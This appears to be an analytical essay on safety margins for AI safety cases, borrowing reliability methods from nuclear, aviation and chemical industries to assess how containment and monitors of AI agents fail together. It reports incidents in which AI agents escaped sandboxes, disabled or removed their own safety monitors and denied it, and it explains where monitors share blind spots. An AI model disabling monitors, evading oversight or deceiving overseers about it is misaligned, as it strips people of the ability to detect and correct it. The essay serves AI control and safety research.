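Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version ran on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independence would predict. They rejected the independence model at the 99%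 confidence level.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, but it covered only one program, so it can't show how strong the dependence is elsewhere. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability required of life-critical systems.

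Eckhardt and Lee had published a theoretical explanation in 1985. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if two teams work in complete isolation, both are more likely to fail on a difficult input:

P(both versions fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The versions therefore fail independently overall only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 90% of a model's dangerous actions are ordinary and 10% are clever, and that each monitor misses 2% of the ordinary ones and 32% of the clever ones. Each monitor then misses 5% overall. Two monitors together miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32² = 1.06%, about four times the 0.25% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

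In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how much the inputs that are difficult for one version also tend to be difficult for the other, and which can be negative. If the second monitor missed 5.3% of the ordinary actions and only 2% of the clever ones, it would still miss 5% on average, but the pair would miss just 0.16%, which is less than if they failed independently. So deliberate diversity can work very well if the second safeguard is good at catching what the first tends to miss.

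Containment and monitoring could also be weak against the same attempts. Keep the monitor that misses 2% and 32%, and suppose containment fails against 0.5% of the ordinary attempts and 5.5% of the clever ones, which averages 1%:

20 × (0.9 × 0.005 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.32) = 0.037 serious incidents a year

The risk is almost twice the limit, even though both averages match the company's test results and the two safeguards share no equipment. Nearly all of the risk comes from the tenth of attempts that are clever.

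Language models make it easier for companies to repeat the old mistake of assuming that different versions of a program fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions of one program because language models have made them much cheaper to write. A company could have a model write ten monitoring programs in an afternoon, but these are less likely to differ from one another than programs written by 27 people.

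### Correlated errors between language models

Recent measurements suggest that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

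Choosing a monitor from another developer may help less than hoped. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. A monitor reviewing an agent's work could likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

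These percentages are not estimates of β, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, while a safety case requires the rate at which the second fails when the first has failed. Also, a monitor that only decides whether to flag an action can miss it in just one way, so there is no choice among wrong answers.

Counts of questions that defeat every model are closer to what a safety case needs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. Fifteen independent models would all be wrong on only 0.003% of questions even if each of them were wrong half the time. (Errors in an answer key could account for some of these cases.)

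A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Instead of taking a vote, a company could stop an agent as soon as any monitor raises a flag, and would then miss only what all of them miss. This would cause more false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would flag 14%. The models were tested on exam questions, so the correlation between monitors watching real agents could be higher or lower.

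### Separation, diversity and simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing an AI system with a guard that uses no AI. For example, an AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace. Conventional navigation software can check the drone's position and override the controls if it leaves that region, and this check doesn't depend on knowing what the AI is trying to do. Engineers can analyse the software thoroughly because it is simple.

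For an AI agent in training, the nearest equivalent is a network boundary that blocks all access to the internet. A persuasive chain of thought has no effect on the boundary, so it is unlikely to share a monitor's main weakness. People can still configure it wrongly, as the September incident showed, but they can inspect its rules one by one, which nobody can do with a neural network. However, it makes the agent much less useful. An employee's coding assistant often needs the internet, so this safeguard is least available in internal deployment, where OpenAI relies most on safeguards that involve AI.

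Separating safeguards removes shared things that could make them fail together. OpenAI's Control Room stops a model's output in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. After the September incident, the company also added network blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. The two layers should help if one breaks, but the same team might misconfigure both because of one misunderstanding.

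Using different safeguards probably helps most when they also rely on different evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise designs for self-driving cars in which a separate safety system uses the main system's picture of the road. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, neither system will brake. Two monitors that read the same transcript have this problem even if different companies built them. If the second monitor read network logs instead, it would have a better chance of catching what the first missed.

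Weaker safeguards can be worth having even when a safety case can't justify multiplying their failure probabilities with those of the other safeguards. Nuclear plants usually have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that acts when the plant approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system. The safety argument is based on the shutdown system, and the limitation system mainly reduces how often the plant needs it. An AI company could likewise base its safety claim on the network boundary and use monitors to reduce the number of attempts that reach it.

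### Estimating beta from few failures

To measure β directly, a company has to see containment fail and check whether the monitor was still working. The company in the running example has seen one containment failure in 100 tests. If the monitor was working during that failure, the 95% upper bound on β is 95%. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 containment failures with the monitor working every time. At 1 failure per 100 tests, that means about 2,900 tests. Lowering the bound to 5.3%, where the margin disappears, would take about 5,600.

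Nuclear operators have had the same shortage of data, so they pool their records of common-cause failures across countries. Engineers without such records can use judgement instead. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, suggests the beta-factor model and gives a method for deriving β from design features. The method is based on experience with electronic equipment, and nobody has calibrated an equivalent for AI agents and their monitors.

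The company could also cause the failures deliberately. It could let an agent out into a simulated internet, disable a shared server or launch an environment from an old template, and see whether the monitor still raises an alert. Running twenty-nine such trials is feasible. They would test only the shared causes that somebody had thought of, but if the monitor missed even one, the company would have found something to fix, which is more useful than a precise estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby also think testing can support modest confidence that safeguards fail independently and can reveal signs that they don't.

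The company doesn't need to know β exactly. Risk in the running example rises linearly with β, so a company that thinks 0% and 20% are equally likely has the same mean risk, 0.029, as one that is certain β is 10%. For its mean risk to pass, the company would have to justify an average β below 5.3%. If it can't, it could cap the reliability it claims for the pair of safeguards, as some industries do, instead of using the multiplied figure.

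## What forms can a safety margin take?

A safety margin can take the form of a cap on claimed reliability. Engineers in other industries also multiply an estimate by a fixed factor, demand high confidence in it, or forbid reliance on any single safeguard. AI developers have added buffers for models that become more capable between tests, and a company can make sure it has time to respond to an alert. Because these margins cover different errors, the company in the running example, which estimates 0.01 serious incidents a year against a limit of 0.02, could pass under one and fail under another.

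### Distance to a limit and the chance of exceeding it

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency once described safety margin as "a fuzzy term", because people use it for gaps between different pairs of values. Its *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) distinguishes the distance between a predicted value and a limit from the probability of exceeding that limit.

Civil engineers have a formula that connects the two. They describe both the load on a structure and its strength with probability distributions, and calculate:

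margin to damage = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a structure's strength has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8, and its load has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. The margin is 30/10 = 3, and if both distributions are normal, the structure fails about 1 time in 740. If both standard deviations double, the means are still 30 apart, but the margin falls to 1.5 and the structure fails about 1 time in 15.

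Nuclear engineers rarely know the full strength distribution, because testing enough reactor fuel or containment buildings to destruction would cost too much. Regulators instead set a limit well below the point of damage, and analysts check that the predicted values stay under it. For example, after a loss of coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C, which is below the temperature at which its oxidation would become self-sustaining. A reactor therefore has one gap between the prediction and the limit, and another between the limit and the damage. The company's limit of 0.02 incidents a year lacks the second gap, because each incident is already serious harm. The company could create one by also setting a limit on escapes, which happen one step before an incident.

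Distance and probability can each mislead when used alone. If the company had run 600 containment attempts instead of 100 and seen the same 1% failure rate, it would be no further from its limit. But with Jeffreys priors, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit would fall from about 27% to about 8%. Conversely, in an example from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, raising a reactor's power increases the peak temperature in some accident from 800°C to 850°C. The chance of exceeding 1,204°C barely changes, but some experts would still say that the plant has lost margin.

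In *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) report the chance that a reactor stays within its temperature limit during a simulated leak in its cooling circuit. The chance was 83% when only the low-pressure pumps were available, but that configuration had a probability of just 0.12%, so the overall chance was 99.98%. Both figures are useful because the overall one hides a poorly protected configuration. An AI developer's average over all its training runs and evaluations could hide an unmonitored evaluation in the same way.

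### A fixed factor on the estimate

The simplest margin is a multiplier. For large aeroplanes, *Factor of safety*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, has set it at 1.5 since at least 1970. Designers multiply the limit load by this factor. The Code's parallel rules for helicopters define limit loads as the maximum loads to be expected in service. A wing expected to carry at most 100 tonnes in service must therefore withstand 150.

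The regulator sets this factor, so a manufacturer can't lower it just because it is confident in its design. Analysts sometimes add a factor to cover a weakness they know about. For example, Yu and colleagues used a temperature limit of 600°C instead of the usual 1,200°C because their simulation was too coarse to capture local hot spots. A factor can also cover errors that nobody has identified. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists margins among the principles of safe design, as an allowance for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

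A factor of three on the total turns the company's 0.01 into 0.03, which is over the limit. The aircraft factor of 1.5 would give 0.015, which passes. But if the company instead multiplies the number of attempts and both failure rates by 1.5 each, the total rises by a factor of almost 3.4, to 0.034, and the safety case fails. A rule that required a factor would therefore have to specify which quantity it applies to.

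A factor as small as 1.5 is enough for wings because engineers can predict the loads fairly well. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that their methods are reliable. Estimates of a monitor's miss rate can be much further off. In the Mythos 5 incident that METR examined, the monitor failed to flag at least half of the actions, which is ten times the 5% that the company in the example assumes. A factor of three would not have covered that error. A factor of ten or twenty might, but it would also block companies whose estimates are good.

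More testing doesn't help a company pass under a fixed factor. If the observed failure rates stay the same, the result after applying the factor is 0.03 whether the company ran 100 tests or 10,000. To pass, it would have to bring the estimate before the factor is applied below about 0.0067, for example by cutting the miss rate from 5% to 3.3%. A fixed factor therefore gives the company a reason to improve its safeguards, but not to measure them more accurately.

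The factor can vary from case to case. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the current US rule on failures of aircraft systems, sets a factor for the structure when a system failure changes the load on it. At the moment of failure, the factor must be 1.5 if the failure is fairly likely, but it can be as low as 1.25 if the failure's probability is near one in a billion per flight hour. An AI regulator could similarly require a larger factor for a rate estimated from few tests, though it would be simpler to ask for a confidence level directly.

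### A required confidence level

In 1989 the NRC began to accept realistic simulations of accidents, provided that analysts also calculated the uncertainty. The usual standard is the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within the limit.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that one common method needs 59 runs of the simulation, each with the uncertain inputs drawn at random. The highest temperature from the 59 runs must be below the limit. The analyst can be 95% confident that this temperature is at or above the 95th percentile, by the same arithmetic that requires 59 clean tests to support a failure rate of 5%.

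It would be a mistake to copy the nuclear numbers directly. If the company showed with 95% confidence that containment and monitoring each fail at most 5% of the time, it could claim only:

20 attempts × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05 serious incidents a year

That is two and a half times the limit. For a reactor, 95% is enough because the criterion applies only after a pipe has broken, which is rare, while the company expects its safeguards to face 20 dangerous attempts every year. The company can usefully copy the practice of stating a confidence level, but it should apply that level to the total risk. The 95th percentile of its total risk is 0.043 or 0.054, depending on the prior, so the company does not meet the limit.

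Under this requirement, more testing can shrink the margin, which a fixed factor doesn't allow. If containment kept failing 1% of the time, roughly 1,000 to 1,500 attempts would bring the 95th percentile down to the limit, even with no further tests of the monitor. A company that multiplied the two upper bounds instead would need about 8,000. The regulator chooses the confidence level, and the company can meet it by testing its safeguards more or by improving them.

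A confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample and any uncertainty the analyst has put into the model, but not for test cases that differ from real attempts or a formula that leaves out a relevant factor.

The method can also require too many runs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers 59 runs per accident practical for a handful of standard accidents but not for the thousands of scenarios in a full risk assessment, where it recommends simpler, cautious values. An AI developer that produces a new version of its model every few days will probably need simpler values too.

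### A claim limit

Oil refineries and chemical works use layer-of-protection analysis, in which an analyst multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. The company's formula is essentially the same. But IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in such plants, limits how much risk reduction the analyst may claim for some safeguards. Its 2016 edition allows at most a tenfold reduction for an ordinary control system, even one that has worked perfectly for years. To claim more, the operator has to build the control system to the standard's stricter requirements.

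The committee that writes the standard chooses the cap. It covers errors that testing is bad at finding, such as design faults that only appear in unusual conditions. With a cap of 1 in 10 for each layer, the company in the example can claim only:

20 attempts × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 serious incidents a year

The safety case exceeds the risk limit by a factor of ten, and a million successful tests would not change that. A third layer, also capped at 1 in 10, would bring the risk down to exactly the limit of 0.02. This creates a bad incentive, because the company would get more credit for adding a third mediocre safeguard than for making the existing two excellent. The third layer may add very little protection if it shares a weakness with the others.

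To deal with shared weaknesses, UK nuclear guidance also limits claims about common-cause failure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats one failure in 100,000 demands as about the best figure anyone can support for a simple system, and expects a worse figure for complex or novel ones. For a single computer-based safety system, UK regulators treat any claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands with great caution.

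The company claims that containment and monitoring fail together 1 time in 2,000, so neither of these limits would affect it. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the pair would raise its claimed risk to 0.02 incidents a year, which would just pass. But even the British figure for simple systems would rule out some ambitious claims. With 20 attempts a year and a joint failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the lowest risk the company could claim is 0.0002 incidents a year. That is 2,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million from Buhl and colleagues' sketch. To meet such a strict limit, a company would have to argue that the model rarely or never makes dangerous attempts, or that its attempts couldn't cause serious harm.

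Choosing a claim limit for AI monitors is difficult because nobody has experience with them comparable to the decades of experience with control systems that process engineers can check their limits against. A cap of 1 in 10 may be too strict for a network boundary that engineers can inspect rule by rule, but too lenient for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, given that the monitor in METR's analysis missed far more than one action in ten.

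### A rule against single failures

Aviation rules go further than a cap. Regulation 25.1309, which the FAA revised in 2024, requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Under the FAA guidance, designers have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. They may make an exception only where any experienced person would agree that the failure could not happen, and they can't use a probability calculation to justify the exception.

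The rule is strict because it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The earlier template, which sets both the network rules and the connection to the monitor, would break the rule even if an error in it occurred only once in a million launches. A design in which an escaped model could switch off the monitor would also break it, because the containment failure would lead to the monitoring failure.

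This kind of margin protects against overconfidence in a single safeguard, and an assessor can apply it without knowing any failure rates. Before the ExploitGym runs of July 2026, an assessor could have noticed that monitoring was missing just by asking what would happen if the sandbox failed.

The aviation rule also covers failures that nobody notices. When a catastrophe requires two failures and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA requires, among other conditions, that the combined probability of the hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000. A monitor that has stopped working without anyone noticing is a hidden failure. In the earlier fault-tree example, the monitor was offline 2% of the time, which would be 20 times the aviation cap if nobody noticed. The company could shorten such outages by sending the monitor a fake dangerous action every few minutes and checking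 that it raises an alert.

A structural rule doesn't limit how often two independent safeguards fail. If containment and the monitor each failed half the time, the company would have five serious incidents a year without breaking the rule. Aviation regulators therefore combine the rule with a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, which must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. They interpret this figure loosely and may accept a calculated result up to three times higher. In the running example, the same tolerance would raise the limit from 0.02 to 0.06, and even the company's 95th percentile would pass. The FAA can be lenient because it uses the numbers to supplement the structural rule and engineers' judgement, but a safety case that depends mainly on its numbers can't safely allow the same tolerance.

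A different kind of test can help a company comply, but more repetitions of the same test won't. For example, if engineers deliberately disable a shared server and the monitor stops reporting, they have found a single point of failure that they need to remove.

### A capability buffer

All of these margins apply to the model as the company tested it, but the model may soon become more capable. A capability buffer allows for capabilities the model could gain before the next round of tests. AI developers usually set this buffer themselves, in their safety frameworks.

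Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, planned new evaluations for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Because a model could reach a dangerous level between evaluations, the company designed early-warning tests to trigger before that point. The framework's 2025 versions call this trigger an alert threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a buffer below the dangerous level.

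These buffers protect arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A safety case based on safeguards instead needs a buffer for how quickly the safeguards get worse as the model improves. In the running example, the company could require its safety case to hold for a model that doubles both failure rates. As before, that gives a risk of 0.04, so the safety case would fail. The existing margin covers an increase of only about 41% in each failure rate, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

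The size of the buffer should depend on how often the company tests. If, for illustration, each failure rate doubled every year, the risk would quadruple every year and double every six months. With tests every six months, a company that measured 0.01 would reach the limit of 0.02 just as the next test was due. With tests every three months, the risk would grow by a factor of 1.41 between them, so the company could set its alert threshold at 0.014 instead of 0.01. Testing today's model more thoroughly would not reduce the buffer needed to cover growth between tests.

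The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began its work on safety margins because operators were running reactors at higher power and for more years, and keeping fuel in them longer. Each change might meet every requirement on its own, but several together could reduce the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, an AI company could approve updates to its model, its monitor and its agents' tools one at a time without ever testing the combination.

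A buffer fails if capability jumps by more than the developer allowed for, or if the measure of progress doesn't track the danger. Effective compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows it in advance, but nobody has shown how much a sixfold increase raises the chance that a model escapes from a sandbox or misleads a monitor. OpenAI found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, but the finding doesn't establish how much harder.

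### Time to respond

A margin can also be an amount of time. The company in the example assumes that it always stops the model once the monitor raises a flag, which is true only if serious harm takes longer than the response. A time margin sets a minimum interval between the flag and irreversible harm.

Regulation 25.1309 requires aircraft systems to tell the crew about unsafe conditions early enough for them to act. In its guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew responded late or did nothing, and warns them not to rely on the crew in place of good design. Reactor designers in several countries plan for automatic systems to handle roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident without human help. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has suggested scoring the time available to operators on a scale from zero to one, so that analysts can combine the score with other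 measures of margin.

For the running example, suppose staff take 30 minutes on average to stop a model after an alert, and their response times follow an exponential distribution, with many short responses and a few very long ones. The chance that they take longer than *t* minutes is then e^(−t/30).

| Time between alert and irreversible harm | Chance that staff are too late | Serious incidents a year |
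|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 36.8% | 0.080 |
| 60 minutes | 13.5% | 0.036 |
| 90 minutes | 5.0% | 0.019 |
| 120 minutes | 1.8% | 0.013 |

The company needs about 88 minutes to stay within the limit, nearly three times its average response time. Alternatively, it could cut that average to 20 minutes, and an hour would then be enough. Very slow responses are probably more common in practice than under this distribution, especially at weekends.

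Besides responding faster, a company can give itself more time to respond. It could limit how much data an agent may send per minute, or make irreversible actions wait for approval. These measures help even if the monitor is slow.

A time margin doesn't help when the monitor misses an attempt altogether. It can also shrink even if the safeguards stay the same, because a faster model does the same damage sooner. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, more than 30 hours passed between the alert and the breach of Hugging Face, but more capable agents might have needed only an afternoon. Further tests of the monitor's miss rate won't show whether the margin has shrunk. The company would have to measure how quickly its current model can cause harm, and hold unannounced drills, including at weekends, to find out how quickly its staff respond.

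### The same company under each rule

The table applies one version of each margin to the company's original results, and then to those of a company that made 600 containment attempts, of which 6 succeeded. The limit is always 0.02 serious incidents a year.

| Margin | Version applied | 100 containment attempts | 600 containment attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | Three times the estimated risk | 0.03, fails | 0.03, fails |
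| Confidence level | 95th percentile of the risk | 0.043 to 0.054, fails | 0.022 to 0.024, narrowly fails |
| Claim limit | At best 1 failure in 10 per layer | 0.2, fails | 0.2, fails |
| No single failure | No shared cause may defeat both safeguards | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Capability buffer | Both failure rates double | 0.04, fails | 0.04, fails |
| Time margin | 60 minutes to respond, 30 on average | 0.036, fails | 0.036, fails |

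Only the confidence level changes with the extra 500 attempts. Of the six forms, it therefore lets a company benefit most from gathering more evidence, but it is also the easiest to satisfy with many unrepresentative tests. The fixed factor and the claim limit are cruder, but a company can't meet them by repeating tests it already knows it will pass.

The results depend heavily on the numbers chosen for each rule. The company would pass with a factor of 1.5 instead of three, a cap of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, or two hours to respond instead of one. Combining rules also compounds their margins. If the company multiplied its 95th percentile by three, it would get 0.13 to 0.16 incidents a year, around seven times the limit. Some of the extra margin might be justified, since the percentile covers sampling error and the factor can cover errors that nobody has identified. But if the regulator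 chose the factor partly to allow for small samples, the company would be counting the same uncertainty twice.

A company that chooses its margin after seeing its results could probably find one that it passes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a procedure for judging whether a military system's risks are acceptable, warns that when a system fails its criteria, the project team may be tempted to change the criteria before trying to reduce the risk. The procedure makes a project safety committee responsible for setting the criteria and tells it to keep them consistent across projects. It also tells the team to record them, for example in the safety management plan. An AI developer could likewise write down the rule for its margin, including the numbers, before it starts testing.

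## Should safety cases be required to include a margin?

A developer can adopt any of these margins voluntarily. If a margin were required, a safety case whose best estimate only just met the acceptance limit would fail.

### The case for a requirement

The company in the running example could go ahead with a system whose true risk is over the limit, or it could hold back a system that was safe enough. Suppose the first mistake costs *k* times as much as the second, and *p* is the probability that the true risk is over the limit. Going ahead then has the lower expected cost only if:

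p × k < 1 − p, which means p < 1/(k + 1)

With the company's original tests and Jeffreys priors, *p* is about 27%, so the company should proceed only if wrongly proceeding is less than 2.7 times as bad as wrongly waiting. If it is 19 times as bad, *p* has to be below 5% for the company to proceed. A regulator that demands 95% confidence has therefore implicitly chosen a ratio of 19. That ratio might be reasonable for a recoverable break-in, but it is surely far too low for an irreversible loss of control over an AI system.

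This calculation treats a risk slightly over the limit the same as one far over it. If the harm is proportional to the number of incidents, the mean risk is enough to decide on, and the regulator can allow for severity when it sets the limit. The argument for extra caution is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because a company that waits can still go ahead next year with better evidence.

Even honest estimates tend to be too low among the systems that pass. If estimates are equally likely to be half the true risk, exactly right or double, a third of unsafe systems with a true risk of 0.03 incidents a year will get an estimate of 0.015 and pass. Multiplying the estimates by 1.5 would stop all of these systems, but it would also stop some safe ones. Among systems with a true risk of 0.015, the share that passes would fall from two thirds to one third.

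Developers' estimates may also be biased, since developers write their own safety cases and lose money if they fail. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that competition discourages AI companies from giving honest accounts of total risk, which could put off investors and alarm policymakers. A margin can offset a modest bias, but a company that knows the factor in advance can lower its estimate to compensate. If a margin is required, someone outside the company therefore needs to check the estimate.

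The operating record is also short. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough. And the record goes out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme. The reviewers point out that DeepMind is working to add some of those abilities because they make a product more useful, so they want such a safety case to justify how long it stays valid.

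### Counting the same uncertainty twice

Risk analysts can object that a full probabilistic risk assessment already includes the uncertainty. The company's mean of 0.016 incidents a year, calculated with Jeffreys priors, already allows for the small number of tests. Multiplying it by three gives 0.048, which partly counts the small sample twice.

The usual reply is that an assessment includes only the uncertainty somebody has modelled. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 one OpenAI agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and three days later another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The formula used by the company in the running example has no term for agents disabling their monitoring.

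The company could add a term for tampering to its risk estimate. If agents disable the monitor during 1 attempt in 20, and the monitor misses its usual 5% of the rest, then 9.75% of attempts go unnoticed and the risk is 0.0195 a year, just inside the limit. Once the estimate includes tampering, the company no longer needs the part of a margin that was there to cover it. Doubling 0.0195 to 0.039 for that reason would count tampering twice.

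The objection therefore holds only for uncertainties that the model includes. A regulator could deal with this by requiring the developer to list what each allowance covers, though nobody can do this for an allowance meant to cover unforeseen problems.

### Cautious assumptions and comparisons between options

Cautious assumptions can also lead a company to choose the worse of two designs. Suppose the company has an established monitor, with an estimated risk of 0.015 incidents a year, and a new one with an estimate of 0.008. The rule requires multiplying the estimate by 1.2 for established designs and by three for new ones. The established monitor passes with an adjusted risk of 0.018, while the new one fails with 0.024, even though its estimated risk was about half as high before the adjustment.

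A company can avoid part of this problem by reporting both figures, using the best estimates to compare designs and the adjusted ones to decide whether either may go ahead. That works when the company can wait for more tests of the new monitor. But if a system is already running with an old monitor that leaves a risk of 0.03, rejecting the new one for lack of evidence keeps the more dangerous system in use.

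For such decisions, a comparison may be better than an absolute limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a marginal-risk argument, in which the developer shows that a system is no less safe than an accepted alternative. The weakness is that small increases in risk can add up across versions. If each new version could be 10% riskier than the last without anyone detecting the difference, the company's risk could rise from 0.01 to 0.021 in eight versions, which is over the limit, even though every version appeared to pass its comparison.

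### A factor on an unfounded number

Multiplying an estimate by three achieves very little if nobody knows whether a model will make 20 dangerous attempts a year or 2,000. Collman and his co-authors still think developers should quantify their uncertainty. In their view, even an order-of-magnitude guess is informative, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

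This is a good argument for making the guess, but a weaker one for applying a small safety factor to it. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a result of 0.03 after the safety factor is barely more reassuring than 0.01 before it, and the extra step may make the number look more reliable than it is. The reply works for containment and the monitor, where the company has test data, but not for the number of attempts, unless the company finds a way to measure it.

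Adding more of the same protection may also be the wrong remedy. Collman and colleagues mention old pressure vessels and bridges, which engineers built with thick walls and extra supports because they couldn't calculate the loads precisely. The extra material did not prevent some from failing through brittle fracture or wind-induced vibration. The October incidents look similar. A factor of three on a 5% miss rate allows for 15%, but a monitor that an agent has removed misses everything until somebody notices. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI is now addressing the cause directly by making monitoring harder for models to disable.

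A regulator also needs to know what evidence would be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 50% for showing that its assurance processes would meet its own thresholds. OpenAI had described only "potential" tests of its safeguards, including tests of whether monitors catch harmful behaviour with high recall, and had not said what results would be sufficient.

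### False alarms, delay and cost

A company can lower its monitor's miss rate by making it more sensitive, but this usually produces more false alarms. Suppose the agents in the running example take 10 million actions a year, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 27 a day. To meet a factor of three, the company makes the monitor sensitive enough to miss only 3.3% of dangerous actions, and it then wrongly flags 0.5% of actions, or about 137 a day.

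At ten minutes each, the extra alarms increase the workload from about one full-time reviewer to about five, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Reviewer fatigue is more worrying, because only about one alarm in 2,600 is now real. If tired reviewers dismiss one real alarm in 20, the company stops 0.967 × 0.95 = 91.9% of the attempts that get past containment, and the stricter monitor raises the risk from 0.010 to 0.016.

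Automated review can help sort false alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes its first layer to catch as much as possible, accepts the false alarms, and uses later layers to sort them. This fails if the later layers dismiss real cases, so a company using this approach would have to test all the layers together at the sensitivity it plans to use.

Stricter safeguards add expense and delay. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that OpenAI monitors, and that tighter security brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. Some work had to wait for OpenAI to upgrade its environments. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work, which suggests that a strict rule can also delay research meant to reduce risk.

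However, leaving out a margin causes delays too. OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks in August, and paused training again in September, after safeguards had failed. When a margin would have prevented such a pause, the margin's net burden is smaller than it looks. This argument is much weaker for a model that can't do serious damage, because a failure might be less of a burden than the extra monitoring.

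### Moving the work to less careful developers

A margin might also raise the total risk if customers or researchers switch to a company without one. Suppose a careful developer halves its risk from 0.01 to 0.005, but the delay sends a fifth of its work to a rival that would create 0.05 incidents a year with the full amount. The total becomes:

0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014 serious incidents a year

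This is worse than the original 0.01. With these numbers, the margin does more harm than good if more than a ninth of the work moves.

One reply is to require the same margin of every developer, and at least one large developer has asked for common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. But a national rule doesn't stop work from moving abroad, and it doesn't help if regulators enforce it only against the developers that publish their safety cases.

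Competition can also be a poor excuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the world will need powerful AI to defend against rogue agents, but he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer that relies on the competition argument should at least estimate how much work would move to rivals and how much riskier those rivals are. I expect few safety cases to contain either estimate.

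### The MIRI critique

Collman, Rogero and Brewer published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views are their own, not the institute's. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025. Some of these frameworks have since changed, and the OpenAI version they used dates from 2023.

They mainly object that developers list individual risks without estimating the total. None of the five frameworks had a process for estimating the probability of known and unknown dangers before and after safeguards, or gave a numerical level of acceptable remaining risk. The frameworks also often described what happens to models that reach a dangerous capability, which hid the possibility of a mistaken assessment. A developer can only know which models it has assessed as reaching that capability, so a model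 whose tests missed the danger would get no extra protection.

They ask developers to publish, or at least show to auditors and regulators with the power to halt the work:

- the total risk they expect to create
- how reliable their safeguards are
- how often their tests give false positives and false negatives
- how much remaining risk they would accept
- how they arrived at each figure

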